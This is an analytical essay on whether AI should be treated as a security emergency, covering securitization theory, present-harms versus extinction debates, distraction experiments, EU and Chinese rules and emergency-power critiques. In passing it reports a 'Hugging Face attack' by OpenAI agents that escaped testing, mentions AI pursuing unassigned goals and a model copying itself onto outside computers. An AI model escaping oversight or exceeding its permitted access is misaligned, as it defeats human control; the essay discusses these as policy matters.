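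People who start from cases like this often say that AI threatens "society", by which they can mean fundamental rights, democratic self-government, a community's identity or public order. Protecting these can require opposite policies. Someone who cares about rights would want to restrain the tax authority, while an official who worries about disorder might want to give it more data.

### A community that fears losing itself

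Wæver, of the Copenhagen School, defined *societal security* in 1993 as "the ability of a society to persist in its essential character" as conditions change and threats appear. A society in this sense is any large group whose members think of themselves as "we". It needs its identity to survive, which can conflict with a state's need for sovereignty. For example, several governments have treated Kurdish identity as a danger to the unity of their states, and measures that made those governments feel safer made Kurds less safe.

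Wæver and his colleagues were thinking of European integration and migration, but they also considered the influence of a stronger neighbouring culture. Their example was France, which protects its films and music from American competition. AI could have a similar influence because developers train the leading models largely on English text. If a chatbot works better in English, Icelandic teenagers have a reason to use less Icelandic. Iceland's government responded in 2023 by working with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, which required no emergency powers.

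Poorer countries have less bargaining power with AI companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that visions of utopia and doom and the usual lists of immediate harms both fail to adequately describe what AI could do to the global South. It asks whose livelihood is at stake when rich countries rank existential risk first, and notes that Kenya suffered misinformation campaigns before large language models existed.

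Critics of societal security, including Bill McSweeney and Tobias Theiler, object that it treats a society like a single person with a settled character. Members of a nation disagree about what makes them a nation. As with appeals to humanity, whoever declares the threat can also define the group and present fellow citizens who disagree as part of the danger.

### Rights and self-government

Rights belong to each person, who can assert them against the majority and the state, whereas democracy belongs to citizens collectively. AI could weaken democracy by flooding an election with falsehoods or by giving a few people so much power that voters can no longer restrain them.

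Many specialists take these dangers seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralization of power (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent) and, tied at 21.6 per cent, dangerous capabilities and the loss of "consensus reality", a shared view of basic facts. Three of these five risks concern how people govern themselves and agree on what is true. But fewer than three in ten experts chose even the top risk, and the question was about harm, which need not threaten anything's survival.

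Rights campaigners seldom make a full securitizing move, which would include demanding emergency powers, even when their language is dramatic. Such powers usually weaken the courts, privacy and free expression that campaigners want to protect. Most ask instead for enforceable laws, public records and a way to appeal.

### The case for putting present harms first

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are among the best-known researchers who want attention on the harms AI already causes. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper Gebru wrote with Bender and others, argued that language models string together likely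 words without understanding them and repeat the prejudices in their training data. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors rejected the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

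Their case depends partly on who the victims are. A parent whom the tax authority falsely accuses can be named, has a case file and can sue an official, whereas extinction would harm everybody at some later date and may be caused by a machine that does not exist yet. Gebru gives an example of how this changes priorities in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). In 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. By that standard, even a certain harm will always rank below possible extinction if it ruins or kills only some people.

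*Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint from *Nature*'s editors, who in a 2023 editorial called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks". But the two sides disagree about whether extinction is an actual risk, and calling it speculative does not settle how likely it is. It can also be reasonable to prepare for a threat before it appears, as when a government prepares for a pandemic that has not started.

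### Who gains authority from talk of extinction

Gebru and Bender also argue that predictions of doom give power to the companies that make them. When a product is faulty, the buyer complains, a court examines the product, and the maker pays. But if the maker describes its product as a mind that may soon exceed human control, ordinary inspectors seem unqualified to judge it and the engineers who built it seem indispensable. Gebru told Duran that the coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

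In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Bender sees the same problem in news coverage. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she complains about how journalists decide who counts as an expert, and the magazine contrasts their credulity towards industry insiders with the "sceptics box" they reserve for critics.

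Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded Adaption, does not consider extinction a credible risk. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says that the September 2026 calls for a slowdown were partly about which large companies would "get to dictate the pace". Smaller developers and poorer countries would have to accept whatever access those companies allowed. Gebru applies similar reasoning to governments. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her concern that decisions about AI can leave public debate altogether if national security becomes the only way to discuss AI.

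The claims about motive are hard to test. Gebru thinks the companies played up the danger before selling shares to the public and now use it as an excuse for not selling them. That motive would explain either decision, so neither can confirm it. The argument about authority is stronger because it doesn't depend on motive. An executive who convinces legislators that only his engineers understand the danger gains just as much influence whether or not he is sincere.

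The charge of self-policing fits some proposals better than others. Amodei has asked for laws on auditing and pacing that would bind his own company. But he would probably have a large say in drafting them, and a law that suits the biggest developers could still shut out smaller ones.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried to give the criticism a scholarly basis by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They concluded that speculation about existential risk harms efforts to regulate the damage AI does now. Their review is useful evidence of how academics argue, but it cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

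One of Bareis and colleagues' American examples even counts against their argument. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made safety tests mandatory and exposed large developers to legal liability. The bill was aimed at catastrophes and would not have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software, but it would have reduced the companies' freedom. Bareis and colleagues also credit ties between the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to make existential risk central to policymaking. This is unconvincing, because Andreessen has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill people, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

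### Where the two concerns meet

Fear of extinction can lead people to demand more public control over AI companies. In July 2026, Abdul El-Sayed, then a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines, in a plan called "AI Under Democracy". In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, El-Sayed said the plan did not go far enough and backed a pause in development. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* quotes him saying that such a risk should not be left to "the richest, most powerful corporations in the world". The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason for aggressive regulation.

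*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* generalizes the point: claims that one worry about AI crowds out another should usually be presumed false. Outside audits, incident reports and legal liability would help both people wronged by an algorithm and those who fear losing control of a future system. Even the "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with parts of the pause letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for systems that mark media as synthetic, which their own paper had proposed.

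Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing systems could worsen dangers researchers had already identified. For instance, a public that no longer agrees on basic facts might handle a severe pandemic badly. Someone who worries only about extinction would then have a reason to care about misinformation today.

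Some measures would serve only one of the two causes, though. A limit on the computing power used to train new models would not have helped the Dutch parents, because the scoring program used to accuse them was crude. A ban on biased hiring software would do little to slow the development of superintelligence. If a legislature has time for only one bill, supporters of the two causes may have to compete.

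*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction objection into two claims, that talk of existential risk has effects like more hype and investment, and that these effects draw effort away from present harms. Both claims need evidence. The release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment does not necessarily reduce concern about bias. The objection is more plausible when executives resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves, or when speakers discuss only future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

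### Testing for distraction

One version of the objection can be tested experimentally. If stories about extinction distract the public, people who have just read them should care less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024.

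Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read about AI as a catastrophic danger, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with short introductions. The fourth, a control group, read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would respond to the content rather than the writing. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms. Because this question mixed how probable a harm was with how serious it would be, the second study asked about likelihood and impact separately, and the third used all three measures.

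Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Study | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
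| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | not asked | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it contradicts the distraction objection. The only result that supports that objection is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not appear again in June. But the June sample was entirely American, so it could not show whether the fall was real among British readers. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

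The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or misinformation. But they measured opinions straight after reading, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister who funds one programme may have to cut another. The studies took place two years before the Hugging Face attack made warnings about uncontrolled AI front-page news. Gilardi draws a moderate conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

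No other team appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but two studies are related. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's result, though it may only mean that anxious people worry about everything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Warnings of extinction may therefore be a poor way to recruit supporters, but this doesn't show that they distract people from other harms.

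Institutions could still be distracted even if individuals are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show who sets agendas, receives funding and attracts regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

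Events in 2023 give some support to each side. At the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. But President Biden's October executive order covered bias, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. The Ford Foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years that August, up from $1 million over three years in 2021. Nobody knows what governments and donors would have done without the warnings. A convincing test would have to track budgets and legislative time over several years in countries where talk of extinction spread to different degrees.

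### Protecting citizens, protecting stability

If legislators turn to the harms AI is doing to society now, they still have to decide whom the law should protect, and from whom. The European Union's AI Act and China's rules for generative AI differ on this.

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans some *social scoring*, the use of AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city could not refuse someone housing because software had lowered their score for late library books. The European Commission's first draft covered only public authorities, but the final text also binds companies, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The referent object is the citizen, and the law treats both governments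 and businesses as possible threats.

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under a technical document issued in February 2024, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The referent object here is a social and political order, and the danger includes what citizens might read or say. The rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which suggests that public speech is the main concern.

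Neither text is purely of one type. The same Chinese article requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health, so it protects individuals from companies, though it does little to protect them from the state. The European act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may not apply when an intelligence agency scores a European. It also lets police use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack.

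Democracies can also restrict political choice in the name of protecting society. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok that had helped the leading candidate. The judges cited, among other reasons, the opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. The authorities later barred that candidate from the new election, held in May 2025. The ruling discarded more than nine million votes, though its supporters could say that it protected voters from manipulation.

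## The case for keeping AI in ordinary politics

Someone can believe that AI endangers voters, workers or the whole species and still want legislatures, courts and regulators to deal with it under the usual rules. The case for ordinary politics depends on how treating AI as an emergency affects political decisions, and on whether exceptional powers would work against this particular danger.

### What emergency treatment costs

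In ordinary politics, a minister who wants to restrict AI research has to explain the restriction's drawbacks, listen to the people it would harm, and accept amendments. Once the minister has persuaded Parliament that the country's survival is at stake, people who raise those drawbacks start to sound indifferent to survival, and debate narrows to how to carry out the plan. This is a large part of why Wæver prefers desecuritization. He regards an appeal to security as a sign that politics has failed to handle a problem.

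Emergencies also encourage secrecy. An official who fears an enemy has good reason to classify test results and limit what researchers may publish. This would remove a useful check on AI, because outsiders can find faults that a model's makers missed, but only if they are free to test the model and report the results. Officials who hold secret information become hard to contradict, and decisions move from legislatures to the executive and security agencies.

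Other governments react too. Critical Legal Thinking describes the *security dilemma*, in which a state takes precautions, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to defend itself or attack, and they take their own precautions until everyone is less safe. If Washington took over its AI laboratories to prevent an accident, it would look to Beijing very much like the start of a weapons programme.

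Emergency powers are also easier to grant than to withdraw. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and successive presidents renewed it for more than two decades. A leader who ends an emergency gains little if no harm follows, but takes the blame if it does. An emergency declared over AI would be even harder to end, because no surrender could mark the end of the threat.

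### Treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for keeping AI in ordinary politics is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies, as they have with other powerful tools. They still consider it a major technology, comparable to electricity and the internet.

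The argument starts from the delay between advances in AI research and their use in the world. After researchers improve a method, companies have to build products on it, and then customers have to reorganize their work around those products. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned from records of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about adopting AI, which gives regulators more time.

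Criminals can use AI without reorganizing an institution such as a hospital, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about misuse. They say that a request to a model often doesn't reveal whether its purpose is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, in email filters, browsers and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. They call this approach *resilience* and contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can have powerful AI.

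They reject nonproliferation partly because it would be hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become harsher to have the same effect. Nonproliferation would also leave many businesses dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

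Their last objection is that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who wants to require licenses for AI research. But the objection also counts against leaving AI companies alone, because reasonable people also reject the belief that AI will remain controllable, and they would have to live with a risk they never accepted.

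### Which measures are extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agreed that it would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how many of three things it does: restrict people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal procedure, for instance through an emergency declaration.

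Only the third feature matches what securitization theory calls extraordinary measures. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data-centre construction has the first two features but not the third. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore against strict regulation, and someone could accept their warnings about emergency powers and still favour tough laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect emergency controls on AI to grow. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, but it was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such measures where they would stop. Advanced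 chips are a partial bottleneck because few factories can make them, but chip controls mainly slow the training of the largest models and do little once a model's weights are released.

People who want to keep AI in ordinary politics can point to one encouraging example from American history. In the 1990s the federal government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This shows that security controls can be reversed, at least when the people they affect can see the rules, challenge them in court and show the public what the controls deny them. A frontier model is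 too large to print on a T-shirt, and if the rules or the reasons for them were secret, a challenge would be much harder.

Resilience depends on a competent government, which is its weakness. Congress would have to fund defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, and agencies would have to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at this. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that most sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They think this failure explains some of the appeal of emergency powers, which a president can use alone.

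### Whether AI will stay normal

Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on a forecast, and they have become more explicit about what would overturn it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organization that will gather evidence on self-improvement, among other subjects.

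This makes part of the dispute testable. Amodei says self-improvement is already speeding up progress, while *At a glance*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter's list of its main essays, includes an August 2026 report that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Both claims can be true, since agents can speed up research without being able to direct it. Two case studies also could not rule out rapid change the following year.

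The Hugging Face attack fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke in. They could answer that the agents needed a way out to the internet and a vulnerable target, and that better defences at either point would have stopped them. That answer supports their case for resilience, but it also gives regulators a reason to inspect a laboratory's work before a product exists.

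The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it safely without aligning it. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier inventions. Its author still thinks the policies *AI as Normal Technology* recommends may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. The case for leaving AI companies alone can therefore also rest on national security and a claimed threat from enemies.

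Others worry that "normal" could make people complacent. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell notes that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects the label itself. Calling a technology normal can close a debate, just as calling it an emergency can, because people seldom ask whether they want a normal technology.

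### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both kinds of framing in American debate. They chose 25 "speech acts", mostly official documents from bodies such as the White House and the State Department, expert texts such as the 2023 statement on extinction and Aschenbrenner's essays, and news articles from CNN and the *New York Times*.

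They then marked passages with 30 codes, or labels for themes such as "threat", "regulation" or "adversary". They took the initial codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

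The clearest contrast is between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, cited as the interim report of November 2019, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In the commission's report, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all codings, about three times the share for "regulation" (3.34 per cent). In the executive order, regulation made up 20.32 per cent, nearly thirteen times the share for militarization (1.60 per cent). The order mostly used the language of risk, though some of its reporting rules rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law.

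Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes its language. A security commission looks for adversaries, while a White House order directed at civilian agencies is meant to identify things to regulate. They also consider whether the president's politics explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they have too few texts to tell.

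Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should move AI from threat-based framing towards risk management and eventually into ordinary policy. Threat language justifies secrecy, diverts money from other priorities and keeps people in a state of crisis. Many useful rules don't need it. The 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and aviation and pharmaceutical companies accept similar duties without a declared emergency. But they think that a system in which the state registered, monitored and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. Risk management also doesn't require naming an enemy, which makes international agreement easier.

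The coding supports the claim that American institutions talk about AI in different ways, but it supports the policy advice much less. It covers what institutions wrote and doesn't measure outcomes, so it cannot show that risk management works better. The two researchers chose the twenty-five texts themselves, so the texts are not a representative sample of American debate, and the researchers report no check on whether another coder would have labelled the passages the same way. Congress created the commission to study national security, so a high count for military themes partly reflects its assignment. The two documents are also four years apart, with a change of president and the release of ChatGPT in between.

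Counting codes doesn't show whether a passage supports or opposes something, so a warning against military AI and a demand for more of it could both count as "militarization". Whole texts are also difficult to classify, and another reader could reasonably swap the labels that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give to the 2023 statement on extinction and the International Dialogues' statements. They call the extinction statement threat-based, though it names no attacker and requests no particular measure. They call the Dialogues' statements risk-based and say these avoid extraordinary measures, though the one from Ditchley Park proposed immediate shutdowns if a system crossed a red line.

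### What "safety" means in three places

Governments can manage AI as a shared risk only if they mean roughly the same thing when they discuss it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) doubt that the European Union, the United States and China do. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and mapped which terms appear near one another.

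Their program moves a window 15 words wide through each text and records which terms share it. Common words often meet by chance, so the program compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The measure, called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), is

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

where P is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. A score of 0 means that the pair meets as often as chance predicts, and 1 that the terms always appear together. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 100 of 1,000 windows. Chance would put them together in about 10. If they share 50, the score is 0.54.

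The program links associated terms into a network. Guo and Zhang treat the terms with the most links as a sign of what a government thinks the problem is, and the terms linked to other influential terms as a sign of how it acts.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most linked terms | high risk, AI system | risk, AI, rights | safety/security, AI |
| Terms with the most influential links | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |
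| Terms closest to "safety" | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

In their reading, Brussels treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, Washington treats it as a system that engineers should make reliable, and Beijing treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They conclude that the three governments use the same words to mean different things, and that agreements on "AI safety" may hide this difference.

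The European result has the firmest basis, because "safety" and "health" appear together in 715 of the 15-word windows. The American result is fragile. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, and "robustness" appears in just 15 windows, which a single use would produce because the sliding window covers each word 15 times. "Finance", supposedly central to how Washington acts, occurs six times and may owe its score to lists of economic sectors. Guo and Zhang name some of their documents but give no full list, so readers cannot tell whether one text accounts for a result. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the overlap between the two in Chinese policy comes from the language itself.

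Even if the pattern is right, it is weak evidence about securitization. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI and ask what happened next. But the network cannot show whether a parliament, a public or a group of officials accepted that anything's survival was at stake, or whether this led them to allow a measure they would otherwise have refused. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and built it largely on existing product safety law. Certificates for high-risk systems could therefore have come from ordinary politics.

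### When ordinary politics may be too slow

Legislatures usually learn from accidents. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, American regulators added circuit breakers that stop trading when prices fall too fast. This way of learning fails if people cannot recover from the first serious accident. The EU took more than three years to turn its draft AI Act into law, and a harmless system could become dangerous in less time. Some scholars similarly argue that climate change is grave enough to need the resources that only an emergency can mobilize.

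Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years and could watch from a distance. If people can recognize a dangerous AI system only by what it does, they may not settle the question until a system causes a disaster.

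Stock-market circuit breakers suggest a better answer. Regulators argued about them in the ordinary way, but the rule now takes effect within moments, without anyone's permission. A legislature could likewise require in advance that a company stop training a model that copies itself onto outside computers, and let a court review the decision afterwards. The stop would be drastic, but the law would already allow it. This only works for dangers that legislators can describe beforehand and inspectors can detect, so a government might still face a case that legislators had not foreseen.

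Risk management also carries a danger, because it can spread security measures widely without any emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that it can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to monitor their own behaviour. An emergency law may have an expiry date, but a risk can always return. Cloud companies might have to check who rents their chips, laboratories to vet their staff, and universities to report unusual experiments. Each rule could be sensible, yet together they could amount to a surveillance system that nobody voted for as a whole. Resilience has the same problem, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI and track access to dangerous materials. Routine controls need courts, published figures and expiry dates as much as emergency ones do.

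### Floyd's test for a justified emergency

Rita Floyd, who proposed one of the looser tests for recognizing a securitization, thinks that securitizing an issue is sometimes right. In her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*, she adapted the just war principles on when a state may fight, how it may fight and how it should stop into conditions for the same three stages of securitization. The claim that AI threatens humanity fits some of these conditions well and others badly.

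Floyd requires a real existential threat, not only a sincere belief in one. Governments can judge whether a threat is real only from evidence. There is now good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, but not that any existing system could kill or permanently overpower humanity. A government that declared an emergency today would therefore be relying mainly on forecasts.

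The referent object must also deserve protection, which for Floyd means that it helps to satisfy basic human needs. Humanity easily meets this criterion, but a company's lead over its competitors would not, nor would "technological maturity" if pursuing it left people's present needs unmet.

Those who declare the emergency must sincerely intend to protect what they say is in danger. Their sincerity is hard to judge when they sell AI. Their willingness to accept rules that cost them money is better evidence than their tone. By that standard, a company that asks for limits on its own models is more credible than one that asks only for limits on its rivals' open-weight models.

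Proportionality requires the expected good to exceed the expected harm. When the threat is extinction, almost any measure can meet this condition. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. A one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to 800,000, and estimates of AI risk vary by more than a hundredfold. The condition restrains governments only if they also count the disasters their measures could cause, including a war over data centres or a lasting tyranny.

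Floyd also requires that emergency measures have a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than less harmful alternatives. An American emergency declaration would not stop laboratories in China, so its success would depend on an agreement with China that the declaration itself might make harder to reach. The federal government has made little use of alternatives such as audits and mandatory safety tests. On present evidence, sweeping emergency measures fail this condition more clearly than Floyd's others, though that judgment would change if the alternatives had failed or time had plainly run out.

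Measures taken during an emergency must target only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. A temporary halt to the largest training runs could meet these requirements because it would affect only a few companies. Searching programmers' homes or banning criticism of the policy would violate them. The worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would meet them only if nothing milder could keep people alive.

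Finally, the emergency must end when the threat does, and governments should then work to stop the threat from returning. A war ends with a surrender or a peace treaty, but nobody has agreed what would show that AI no longer threatens humanity. The proposed ban on superintelligence addresses this better than most plans because it would end once there was scientific agreement and public support. But someone would have to decide which scientists count and how to measure public support, and the officials enforcing the ban would have a stake in those decisions.

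## Does defending the nation crowd out defending humanity?

An American emergency declaration over AI might make an agreement with China harder to reach. Nathan Sears, the Canadian scholar who proposed a framework of existential security for humanity, thought conflicts like this explain why states often fail to act on dangers to everyone. A government that fears for its nation wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but protecting humanity may require them all to hold back. Critics of a race to superintelligence have taken up his argument. Others reply that some of the same dangers threaten governments' own interests, so a measure meant to protect one country can also make the rest safer.

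### Why great powers fail to act

Sears developed the argument in a doctoral dissertation. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, though scholars often date it to 2023. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

No world government exists to speak or act for humanity, so Sears looks to the great powers, which together decide whether a danger to everyone gets exceptional treatment. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger. In *humanity securitization*, everyone is in danger and states must restrain themselves together, while in *national securitization*, the danger is that a rival will overpower the nation. Sears argues that great powers can reach a consensus when their leaders accept the humanity account. When the national account prevails, "fear of 'the Other'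 outweighs fear of an existential threat".

He names three variables that affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade their government, and what political leaders believe about the threats they face. A shifting balance of power, a strong military lobby and a president who distrusts the other side would all favour the national account.

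Sears uses the term *macrosecuritization failure* for cases where governments respond too weakly to a warning about humanity's survival to make people safe. The warning must come from someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue, who presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action as a way to survive. Governments that do too little have failed even if they accept the warning.

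The table sorts the dissertation's ten issues by whether the great powers agreed to treat them as threats to humanity. It follows summaries by Gideon Futerman, the critic of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and by Haydn Belfield in *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to Sears's work. Futerman regards some of the cases of agreement as only partial successes.

| Great powers agreed | Great powers did not agree |
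|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke after a nuclear war) | Global warming |
| Ozone hole | Climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | AI |

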